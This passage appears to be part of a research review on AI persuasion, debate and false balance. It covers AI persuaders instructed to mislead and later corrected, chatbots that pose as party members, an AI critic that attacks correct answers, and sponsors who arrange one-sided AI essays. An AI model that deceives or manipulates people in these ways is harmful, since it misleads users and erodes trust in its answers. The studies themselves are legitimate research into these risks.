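None of these persuaders faced an opposing advocate in the conversation, so they resemble the lone advocates in the debate experiments more than the debaters. The results are weak evidence of what would happen if the misleading AI had to defend its claims. In Costello's first experiment, 26.5% of the claims for a theory were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of the claims against it, so an opponent of the theory would have had more errors to expose.

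The closest thing to a reply in those experiments came at the end, when Costello and colleagues told everyone who had heard the case for a theory that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of the model then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about the chemicals ended at 10%. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, which did not undo the effect of the debunking.

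The contest heavily favored the correcting AI. It spoke last and could read everything the misleading AI had written, as well as that AI's instructions to mislead. Participants had just acknowledged that the misleading AI had probably deceived them, and they received the correction within minutes, before they had repeated the theory to anyone or looked for more support. The experiment shows that people can give up a false belief they have only just acquired, but it doesn't show that an honest advocate would beat a dishonest one on equal terms.

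A fairer test would have the same people talk with two equally strong AI persuaders, in random order, and let each persuader answer the other. No published experiment appears to do this. The debate experiments come close, but they measure which answer people choose rather than how far each side moves their opinions.

Making both sides equally strong would also be hard. Using the same model for both does not guarantee it, as the uneven accuracy of the election chatbots shows. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports spoken conversations in which a model took the position with some people that things had gone "too far" and with others that they had "not gone far enough". The second position had particularly strong effects, even on people who initially disagreed with it. Opinions also shifted when the model had no instructions to persuade anyone.

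An opponent can also attack the speaker instead of the argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. An accusation of bias would therefore be an easy way to weaken an honest AI as well as a dishonest one. It would help people find the truth only if they believed it more readily about the AI that deserved it.

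An AI can also make more claims than an opponent has time to answer. In the experiments with debaters, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation and made about 37 factual claims. Someone working at human speed could make about 12, so most of the AI's claims would go unanswered even if that person only rebutted. A second AI could keep up, but the listener would have to read both. Limiting the length of each side's messages would help, since a similar limit removed the AI's lead over the debaters, but it would also leave an honest advocate less room to explain why a claim is false.

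## What hearing both sides does to opinions

Researchers can check whether an answer about a detective story is correct, but they can't do the same for an opinion on whether a city should limit building or a state should execute murderers. For such questions, they measure how much people's opinions change, how people feel about those who disagree, or how well a group considers its options.

Theories of persuasion make conflicting predictions. Two equally persuasive messages may cancel out. People may instead take whatever suits them from each side and harden in their views. More hopefully, disagreement may make them think better, whether or not they change their minds.

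### When opposing messages cancel out

In political science, a frame is a message that presents an issue in terms of one consideration. A supporter of limits on building might talk about saving open land, and an opponent about the cost of housing. Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when such frames compete in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They first had a separate group of people rate how persuasive various frames were. The group rated open land and housing costs as strong frames. The weak ones were a promise of closer communities, used to support the limits, and a complaint that voters know too little to decide such matters, used to oppose them.

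Participants read frames from one side or from both. A second experiment used the same approach for an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other out. But a strong frame beat a weak one even when people read the weak one repeatedly, and a weak frame sometimes pushed people towards the stronger side. Hearing both sides therefore protects people from one-sided influence only if both sides have a strong case. The result also suggests that a propagandist gains little by repeating one weak argument, although the chatbots in Hackenburg's experiments became much more persuasive by adding new claims.

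A strong frame here is one that audiences find persuasive. In another article that year, Chong and Druckman warned that such frames can rest on exaggerations and lies.

People may use what they hear even if average opinion doesn't move. In experiments published in 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who heard both framings of an issue tended to choose the side that matched their existing values, while those who heard only one were more likely to follow it against their values.

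In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one. Opposing cases should therefore cancel out more when a chatbot puts both in one answer than when a news feed shows one in March and the other just before a vote in April.

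In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss with a chatbot whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One chatbot disputed whatever the student argued, one agreed, and one gave an argument on each side. All three ran on GPT-3.5, a model several generations old. Afterward, 59% of students with the opposing chatbot had changed their stance, compared with 31% of those with the balanced one and 33% of those with the agreeing one.

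The study counted becoming unsure as a change of opinion. Much of the change probably had nothing to do with opposing arguments, since a third of students changed their opinion even when the chatbot only agreed with them. Students who used the balanced chatbot were no more likely to change, perhaps because its two arguments cancelled out. But fewer than 30 students used each chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, even though it changed the most minds.

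### Whether mixed evidence hardens opinions

The best-known evidence that hearing both sides can harden people's opinions comes from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They chose 48 Stanford students, half firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. The students saw each study's result first, then its details, criticisms of it and replies to the criticisms.

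At each stage, the students estimated how far the study had changed their view of the death penalty, on a scale from −8 (more opposed) to 8 (more in favour). The averages below appear in the appendix to Guess and Coppock (2018), *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*:

| What students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the study finding deterrence | +1.3 | +0.4 |
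| Result of the study finding none | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding deterrence | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Details and criticism of the study finding none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When supporters and opponents read only the results, both groups moved in the direction of the evidence. After they also read criticisms of the study's methods and the replies, both groups reported that a study contradicting their view had strengthened it. Competing advocates supply such criticisms and replies, so this result is more worrying for debate than for evidence in general.

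The students also showed biased assimilation: they readily accepted evidence that fit their views and found fault with evidence that didn't. Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs and try harder to refute them, and so judge them weaker.

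Later researchers have confirmed biased assimilation but not the hardening of opinions. The 1979 study relied on students' own estimates of how much they had changed. Four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found polarization on the death penalty when people reported their own change. But according to Guess and Coppock's appendix, no replication that compared people's opinions before and after they saw the evidence has found polarization. Some individuals do become more extreme, and in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao called this a "real but infrequent" result of reading mixed evidence.

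Guess and Coppock also pointed out that the 1979 experiment had no comparison group, because every student read the same mixed evidence. They gave 118 people lightly updated versions of the original materials and got much the same self-reports. They compared these people with others randomly assigned to read two favourable studies, two unfavourable ones, two inconclusive ones, or an inconclusive study paired with a favourable or unfavourable one.

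In this comparison, mixed evidence did not harden opinions. Among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty, people who read one study on each side ended about 0.3 points more convinced that it deters crime, on a seven-point scale, than people who read two inconclusive studies. If mixed evidence hardened opinions, the opponents should have become less convinced. Across three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the evidence. People can evidently judge an unwelcome study harshly and still learn something from it.

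The minimum-wage experiment gave one hint of polarization. People's preferred minimum wages varied more after one pair of opposing videos (a standard deviation of $4.28) than after neutral videos ($2.77). The other three opposing pairs produced standard deviations of $2.94 to $3.32. Guess and Coppock note that opinions can spread out because some people move further than others, even if nobody moves away from the evidence.

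People sometimes changed their beliefs about a policy without changing their support for it. Reading two favourable studies instead of two unfavourable ones raised belief in deterrence by about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Support for the death penalty rose by 0.7 points among supporters but only 0.2 among opponents, and neither kind of evidence had a statistically significant effect on the opponents' support. Someone who thinks executions are wrong can accept that they deter murder and still oppose them, so an advocate may win the factual dispute without changing that person's moral view.

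### Dissent by assignment

A group whose members agree too quickly may benefit from opposition even if none of them holds the opposing view. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared two ways of arranging this opposition. In devil's advocacy, part of the group recommends a plan and the rest criticize it without offering one of their own. In dialectical inquiry, the rest build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate both plans. A third set of groups talked until they agreed.

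Both kinds of assigned opposition, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, led to better recommendations than talking until everyone agreed. Dialectical inquiry also brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. It is the closer of the two to adversarial idea generation because each side makes a full case. But people in the groups without assigned opposition were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

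Opposition seems to work better when the person means it. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing someone assigned to play devil's advocate. Sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking, even when the devil's advocate held the assigned view. In a related experiment published the same year, devil's advocacy led people to think of more reasons for the opinion they already had. These experiments measured what people thought of, not whether they made wise decisions, so they don't contradict Schweiger and his colleagues, and assigned dissent may be better than none even if it is worse than sincere dissent.

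This matters for chatbots because they argue whichever side someone tells them to. A colleague who sincerely objects risks annoying everyone, which suggests she thinks the problem is serious. An assigned critic would have objected to any plan, so the group learns nothing from the fact that it objected and must judge the objection on its merits. Bob, the AI critic that learned to attack correct solutions as readily as wrong ones, had the same weakness. A group would have more reason to listen to a chatbot's objections if the chatbot were free to agree and often did, whether or not it has beliefs as a person does.

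An AI critic also has an advantage over a human one, since a person who plays devil's advocate can lose the group's goodwill. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The seniors controlled part of the junior's pay, which gave the junior a reason to keep quiet. About every eight messages, GPT-4o challenged the emerging view.

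People's satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and their satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. In Schweiger's groups, opposition had lowered satisfaction, perhaps because the critics there were colleagues. A main purpose of the system was to encourage the junior participant to speak up, but people did not feel significantly safer doing so. Lee and colleagues asked people to rate their own decisions but did not assess the decisions independently.

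Two larger experiments used problems with a right answer. In each, group members held different pieces of information and could find the best option only by combining them. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 groups of three, who chose among candidates for a faculty job. GPT-5 assisted two-thirds of the groups by summarising the discussion, prompting quiet members, and playing devil's advocate when people agreed too quickly. It did not know which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with the AI and 32.6% of groups without it. Groups with the AI did better whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

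The experiment did not isolate the devil's advocate's effect, because groups received it along with the summaries and prompts. Dissent alone also doesn't seem to explain the improvement. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and the AI made unanimous votes much more common, so part of the gain may have come from winning over a lone holdout in groups where two people already had the right answer. Groups did share somewhat more of the facts that only one member knew when the AI wrote to everyone. They mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six such facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI.

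Sharing more information does not always improve a group's decision. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025) asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Each group had no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as the facilitator. Facilitation, whether human or AI, had no significant effect on the final decision, even though people shared substantially more information. This experiment had larger groups, an older model, and a different task than Córdova's, so it is hard to say why only Córdova's found a benefit.

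### Arguing politics with a chatbot

Teachers have long had students argue the other side, and in earlier experiments, students who argued against their own views in debates ended up less polarized. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), 527 Americans were assigned to argue for or against their own opinion on issues such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, which took the opposing side. The other 58 wrote an essay alone.

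Arguing one's own side with the chatbot reduced polarization more than arguing the other side, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The study measured affective polarization as the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them on the issue and those who disagreed. This gap shrank by 0.21 standard deviations more among people who argued their own side. The difference is small, so a randomly chosen person from that group would show a larger drop than one from the other group only about 56% of the time. People who argued their own side also moved 0.20 standard deviations further towards the opposing view on the issue. The study did not show that arguing the other side had no effect.

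The comparison with the essay writers helps explain why. The table shows what arguing with the chatbot added, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Arguing one's own side | Arguing the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in affective polarization | 0.33 more (p = 0.058) | No clear difference |
| Shift of opinion towards the other side | 0.43 more | No clear difference |
| Understanding of the other side's perspective | 0.74 more | 0.53 less |

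People who argued their own side spent the conversation, typically about 16 minutes, reading the chatbot's fluent case for the opposite view. Those who argued the other side read a fluent case for what they already believed, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering. The chatbot may therefore have reduced polarization mostly by presenting opposing arguments, as the persuasive chatbots in earlier experiments did, rather than by getting people to see the issue from the other side. However, the essay groups were small, and 17% of the people assigned to argue the other side with the chatbot didn't do so, which probably weakened that task's effect.

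Among people who argued the other side, affective polarization fell by 0.26 standard deviations more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win. The two styles worked about equally well for people who argued their own side.

When participants returned two weeks later to discuss a new issue, those who had argued their own side no longer showed the reduction in affective polarization. Those who had argued the other side had become slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives in general. Arguments that people make themselves may take time to have an effect, as some older theories of persuasion predict. But Zhu and colleagues had not planned this analysis, a third of participants had dropped out, and only ten essay writers were available for comparison.

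Chatbots can also change how people feel about their opponents without presenting opposing arguments. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a "Republican" who also opposed them. Before the conversation, people felt 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other on a 0-to-100 scale.

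A chatbot from the other party that agreed with people reduced this gap by 5.3 points, compared with a chatbot from their own party that agreed. A chatbot from their own party that disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points. A chatbot from the other party that disagreed, as people usually expect an opponent to, reduced it by 3.0 points, but that effect disappeared when the researchers counted only participants who correctly identified the chatbot's position. People's positions on the issue did not change.

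The agreeable opponent and the disagreeing ally reduced polarization by similar amounts, but the opponent mainly made people like the other party more, while the ally mainly made them like their own party less. A campaign could therefore weaken support for its rival by sending the rival's voters chatbots that pose as dissenting members of their own party. The agreeable opponent could also mislead people. After talking to it, they placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position on the issue, but a single invented Republican is poor evidence of what Republicans think.

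At least a month later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again, and nearly all the effects had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still saw themselves as 3.9 points further from that party on the issue. Participants had been most satisfied with the chatbot that shared their party and agreed with them, so people who choose their own chatbot may avoid the kinds that reduced polarization.

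## How a balanced format can hide manipulation

People tend to trust a writer who gives both sides. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) cites laboratory evidence that readers find a news organisation more credible when its article reports both sides of a controversy. A sponsor can exploit that trust without telling an obvious lie, by presenting a settled question as open, choosing which positions get an advocate, paying for better advocates on one side, or selecting true statements that leave a misleading impression.

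### Making a settled question look open

In December 1953, the heads of almost every major American cigarette company met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because the popular press was spreading evidence against their product. According to Trinity College's *Fake News*, they turned to public relations. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them that supporting science would be better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up a research committee, and *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how they paid for studies to amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease. A 1969 internal memo from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson read, "Doubt is our product." Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the whole programme depended on giving academics a conflict of interest.

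The companies also relied on journalists' wish to be fair. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway write in *Merchants of Doubt* (quoted by Farnam Street) that the industry convinced the media that responsible journalists had to present "both sides", then sent editors and publishers material supporting its own side.

Something similar happened with climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, sampled 636 news stories from four leading American newspapers and examined the 340 that discussed whether people were contributing to global warming. More than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that warming was entirely natural, although the main international scientific reports had already rejected it. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, later applied a similar method to 17 newspapers in five countries:

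| What the article conveyed | US newspapers, 1988–2002 | Five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes only | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Mainly human causes | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| Both views about equally | 52.7% | 5.6% |
| Mainly doubt about human causes | 6.2% | 4.2% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the later study covered different newspapers and included editorials and readers' letters. But the drop is large, so false balance about the causes of warming has probably become much rarer in newspapers. McAllister and colleagues note that other researchers still often cite the 2004 figures as evidence of a current problem.

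Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objected that Boykoff and Boykoff's original study confused what the science says with what governments ought to do. The study had also counted balanced coverage of whether to take mandatory action as a bias, and people can accept the science and still disagree about that. The objection does not affect the table, which concerns only the causes of warming, and Inkstain accepted that the study had found significant problems there. Counting articles cannot show whether the coverage misled anyone, and Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) noted that surveys already showed strong public acceptance that greenhouse gases were altering the climate.

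Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this directly. Each of 393 people saw one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of leading economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. Some participants also read a brief comment from an economist on each side.

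When the economists largely agreed, people who read the two comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. When the economists were divided, the comments made little difference. The comments therefore made it harder for readers to tell settled questions from open ones, even though they had also seen the exact percentages.

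The effects were small. In a related experiment, people estimated films' overall scores from a count of good, mixed and bad reviews. Adding extracts from the best and worst reviews lowered the average estimate for acclaimed films only from 90.0 to 88.4 out of 100. But when Koehler repeated the experiment and had people rate each extract, those who had read opposing extracts judged agreement among critics in general to be more than a standard deviation lower. Readers can apparently estimate the scores almost correctly and still think that experts often disagree.

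Koehler used comments of a sentence or two on subjects that few people feel strongly about. He suspected that a more vivid format, such as a video of two experts debating, would have a larger effect. A chatbot that writes a full essay defending the view of the 93% and another defending the view of the 2% may also have a larger effect, though he did not test essays.

Defenders of open contest can reply that the 2% are sometimes right, which is why Mill wanted people to hear them. Koehler's results don't support silencing them. His participants misjudged how many experts held each view, which is a separate question from whether the minority had a good argument.

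### Choosing the positions

Suppose a construction company pays for a public debate on whether a city should build its new stadium by the docks or on the old fairground. Both advocates are honest and equally skilled, and the audience learns a lot about traffic and drainage. But nobody argues against building a stadium, so the company gets its contract whichever advocate wins.

A sponsor can also try to get its own position onto the list. When a US Institute of Medicine expert committee was preparing a report on supposedly less harmful tobacco products, Philip Morris stressed the importance of involving all stakeholders. The committee invited it and other tobacco companies to share information. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, this made the industry and the "health establishment" look like two legitimate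 extremes that needed a mediator, and the companies were satisfied with the resulting report.

An AI system that lists the positions in a debate may leave some out without anyone intending it. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 debates in *The New York Times* and put the same questions to five leading AI models. They counted a main argument as unique if nobody else in the same group had made a substantially similar one. By that measure, 65.3% of the human writers' arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In longer essays from the magazine *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6% and 18.4%.

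One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop trying to make everything sterile. Only two of the nine human writers said something similar. Other writers argued that ideas of cleanliness vary between cultures, or that religious purification is a search for the sacred.

The 3.4% figure probably exaggerates the difference. Kim and colleagues used only one representative argument from each model, and the newspaper had invited its writers, presumably hoping they would disagree. A random group of readers might have repeated one another more often.

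The researchers also asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible, which is closer to asking a chatbot to argue every side. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. Even so, a typical model covered only about half of the distinct arguments that people had made, and all five models together covered 73.9%. Together, they produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

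The models did much better at balancing the two sides. On yes-or-no questions, 49.6% of their varied essays supported the proposition, close to the human share of 49.7%. The models would have looked even-handed in a test that only counted essays for and against, although each model on its own missed about half of the human arguments.

Kim and colleagues measured the variety of arguments rather than their quality, and they relied on an AI to decide which arguments were similar. Roughly half of the models' varied arguments were ones that none of the human writers had made, so the models add positions as well as omitting them. But omissions are hard for readers to notice, and training may make them more common, because all six automatic evaluators the researchers tried tended to prefer essays making common arguments.

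### Paying for better advocates

Two advocates can have equal time even when one has far more money behind it. In 1981, the American Cancer Society and the American Lung Association together spent just under $300,000 on research, while the tobacco industry gave $6.3 million, according to a passage from *Merchants of Doubt* that Eliason reproduces. These figures leave out government research, but the industry could clearly afford to keep its experts supplied with material.

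Oil companies considered a similar approach. Shapiro quotes a 1998 memo in which a public relations representative of the American Petroleum Institute proposed recruiting and training five independent scientists to speak to the media. One measure of success would be the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science.

Sometimes the audience does not know who the advocate is. In 1983 and 1986, the International Advertising Association published reports concluding that bans on tobacco advertising had not significantly reduced smoking. J. J. Boddewyn, a marketing professor, edited them and presented the findings to Congress. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) used industry documents and court testimony to show that the company had written the reports. A debate that included Boddewyn would have looked like one between independent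 experts.

In Shapiro's mathematical model, a fair-minded reporter can help such a sponsor. Her readers cannot tell a fact from a plausible invention, but they know that some reporters secretly work for one side and write one-sided stories. An honest reporter who writes that all the evidence points one way therefore risks looking like one of them. If a sponsor gives her a counterclaim, she can quote it to protect her reputation. Readers may then learn nothing, even though she knows the answer.

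Sponsors have the strongest reason to invent counterclaims when the facts are clear, because a reporter with mixed evidence already has something to quote for each side. Shapiro also found that a rule requiring fair coverage can be counterproductive. A chatbot may face similar pressure if its developer rewards answers that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal, because the safest way to answer a politically charged question of fact is then to report what each side says.

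Shapiro calls his evidence only suggestive. He found a surprisingly weak relationship between following the news and believing in global warming, although people who followed the news knew many more uncontroversial facts. He also admits that the model goes too far in implying that readers never learn, since Americans did come to accept that smoking causes cancer. Unequal funding can delay such learning without preventing it. Cheap AI advocates may reduce the inequality, but McKenna's worry about who controls the supply of arguments would remain.

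### Misleading with true statements

An audience can reach the right verdict in a debate and still be misled about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters who must be accurate and reach the correct verdict can still influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which truths to present, how to frame them and in what order.

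Suppose two AI advocates debate whether a town's water is safe to drink. The water is safe, and the advocate arguing that it is wins. All of its evidence comes from the town's one privately run treatment works, although the public works have equally good results. Residents now correctly believe that the water is safe, but many also think that private companies treat water better. If a company that wants to buy the public works supplied the winning advocate, the debate has served the company's interests.

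In Milgrom and Roberts's model, a rival would reveal what the advocate left out. In the water debate, though, the opponent is trying to prove that the water is unsafe, so mentioning the good results from the public works would damage her case. The two advocates are opposed on the question under debate but not on the one that matters to the sponsor.

In a 1972 memo, a vice president of the tobacco industry's trade association described a strategy of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*. Scientists still had unanswered questions about smoking and cancer, so the companies could raise doubt without lying by asking those questions in public. The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories with mostly accurate claims used much the same method.

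### Labels, open lists and named sponsors

The simplest remedy for false balance is to tell readers where most of the evidence lies. The BBC's governing body recommended something like this in 2014. *A dangerous balancing act* recounts that in 2011 the same body had criticised the BBC for giving "undue attention to marginal opinion" on climate change.

Some evidence supports the idea. *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) reports that false balance can lead people to doubt the scientific consensus. *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, also from Northwestern University, reports that participants gave less weight to those who deny climate change when they also read a statement emphasising that experts broadly agree.

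Koehler's results seem less encouraging, since the opposing comments still influenced his participants even though they had exact figures. But the Northwestern researchers tested the effect of adding a statement of consensus to opposing views, while Koehler tested the effect of adding opposing views to a statement of consensus. Both results make sense if the statement reduces the influence of opposing views without eliminating it.

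Presentation may matter too. Koehler describes an earlier experiment in which figures about expert agreement worked better when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view. He also suggests testing whether readers do better when the number of comments on each side is proportional to the number of experts who hold that view. For the carbon tax, that would mean about 46 supporting comments for every opposing one.

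This kind of label needs a reliable count of expert opinion. Economists and climate scientists have produced such counts, but most disputes lack one. Expert agreement also cannot settle a disagreement about values, and a sponsor who chose the experts could produce a misleading count.

Letting anyone submit a position would help if the list is too short. The *Argument Collapse* figures give some indirect support, because five models together found many more of the human arguments than any one of them did. But rare arguments were still the most likely to be missing, so the list would need contributions from people. Open invitations also suit organised interests, as the Institute of Medicine's experience shows. The organisers would have to merge repeated submissions, or a company could make its position look popular by submitting it a thousand times. Whoever merged them would have some of the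 power that the open list was meant to remove.

Naming sponsors addresses unequal funding more directly. In Shapiro's model, readers learn more if the reporter reveals her own politics. For example, they have little reason to suspect that a lifelong Republican who writes that climate change is real is secretly working for an environmental group. Similarly, a debate could reveal who paid for each AI advocate and what instructions it received.

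Disclosure has two weaknesses. Koehler's participants knew he had picked one comment from each side but did not fully allow for this, so readers may not adjust enough for a sponsor's name either. Sponsors can also lie. British American Tobacco's role in the advertising reports became public through litigation, long after Congress had heard the findings.

### Notes that opponents both find helpful

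Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users write notes that correct a post or add context, and other users rate them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) explains that X displays a note with the post if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful.

A simple majority would not achieve this. Suppose that 90 left-leaning users and 10 right-leaning users rate two notes:

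| Note | Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | Share of all votes | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 69% | 65% |

Note A gets more votes, but note B does better if each group counts equally. X's software works on a similar principle without asking anyone about their politics. It uses past ratings to work out which users tend to disagree. It then splits the support for a note into the part that the raters' usual positions would predict and the part that those positions would not. Only the second part counts towards displaying the note.

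This rule could expose a post that misleads with true statements, because a note can supply the missing context. The rule also makes it harder for a sponsor to get a note published by recruiting like-minded supporters. A determined sponsor could try to get around this by running accounts that pretend to disagree for months before they all approve the same note.

Notes seem to work when they appear. In 2025, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that a note cut further reposts of a misleading post by nearly half, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12%, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared. The same year, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, reported that more than 90% of the notes users had proposed on X had not been displayed.

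The rule surely blocks some bad notes, but it also blocks an accurate note if one side refuses to accept it. This is most likely on the questions where false balance does the most harm. If tobacco companies had persuaded half of the raters that the link between smoking and cancer was uncertain, an accurate note about it might never have appeared. The rule also doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides share.

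AI programs have begun writing notes for X, subject to the same human ratings. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes extending the idea to the whole internet, with AI systems writing the notes and predicting which ones readers will find helpful. It estimates a cost of one to ten cents per post. Predictions would let notes appear sooner, but a writer could then succeed with whatever the predictor scores highly, much as debaters learn to argue in ways an AI judge scores highly.

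### Tools that check the argument for the reader

Forethought also describes software that would highlight doubtful rhetoric as people read. It would mark problems such as loaded language, selective quotation and sources that do not support the claim, and explain each in one line. This could help readers find the flaw in a fluent essay, but the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues left it unclear whether noticing biasing rhetoric protects people from it.

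Cost is one obstacle to checking every sentence a person reads. Forethought imagines someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software runs five checks of 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on every sentence, it processes 3 million tokens an hour. At late-2025 prices, this would have cost at least $1 and perhaps hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Checking a widely read article once and showing everyone the result would be much cheaper.

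Another of Forethought's designs would trace a claim back through its citations to the original data and rate how reliable each link is. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) also recommends systems that record where information comes from. Tracing would quickly show that ten articles all rely on one study. It would have been less useful against the ghost-written advertising reports, because the citations would have ended at the International Advertising Association.

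These are proposals, and nobody has shown that a finished version improves readers' judgement. They also mainly check what is on the page, so the city's residents would not learn from highlighting or tracing that they could do without a stadium. Whoever runs the highlighter could also mark every exaggeration on one side and only the worst on the other, and the service would still look impartial.

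### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules against false balance. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and be willing to make the strongest case for views it does not hold, but this does not justify false balance. Claude's reticence is mainly for questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as it is on the shape of the Earth, Claude should generally say so plainly.

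OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions instruct models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject fairly and to give them attention in proportion to their support. They also forbid models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, and they count selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as steering. These rules address the problem of misleading with true statements more directly than a simple ban on lying does.

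The two approaches could produce different answers about the carbon tax. A model following Anthropic's rule would have to decide whether a 93% majority of economists makes the evidence clear. If so, it would state the conclusion and might mention the dissenters only briefly. A model following OpenAI's rule would need to know how much support each view has, but it would not have to draw a sharp line between settled and open questions. Koehler's experiments suggest that it should also avoid giving the two views one paragraph each, even with the percentages printed above them.

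Both companies also let their models write one-sided essays on request. A sponsor can therefore ask for a persuasive case for a fringe view and a dull one for the mainstream view, then publish them side by side under the heading "You decide". Each essay could comply with the companies' rules, which cover what the model writes but not how the sponsor arranges the essays.

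## Whether persuasion measured in studies reaches public life

Two essays from late 2026 argue that AI persuasion is much less dangerous than the studies suggest, partly because a campaign or a foreign government first has to find people who will listen.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder. In the study of 19 models, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. A campaign whose messages are read but not answered therefore loses about a third of the effect a conversation would have.

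Simon also cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The same budget would then persuade between a third more voters and about twice as many. Campaigns would welcome that gain, but it is modest even though AI text costs almost nothing to produce, because they still have to pay to reach people.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that AI out-persuades experts in studies but says that this does not carry over to the real world. People in experiments volunteer their attention, probably hold their opinions loosely and treat the AI as a trusted source, whereas a canvasser has to win people's attention first. Every campaign and intelligence agency can buy this technology, so Tadepalli thinks its effects should be visible by now. He looked for them in elections and on social media and found none.

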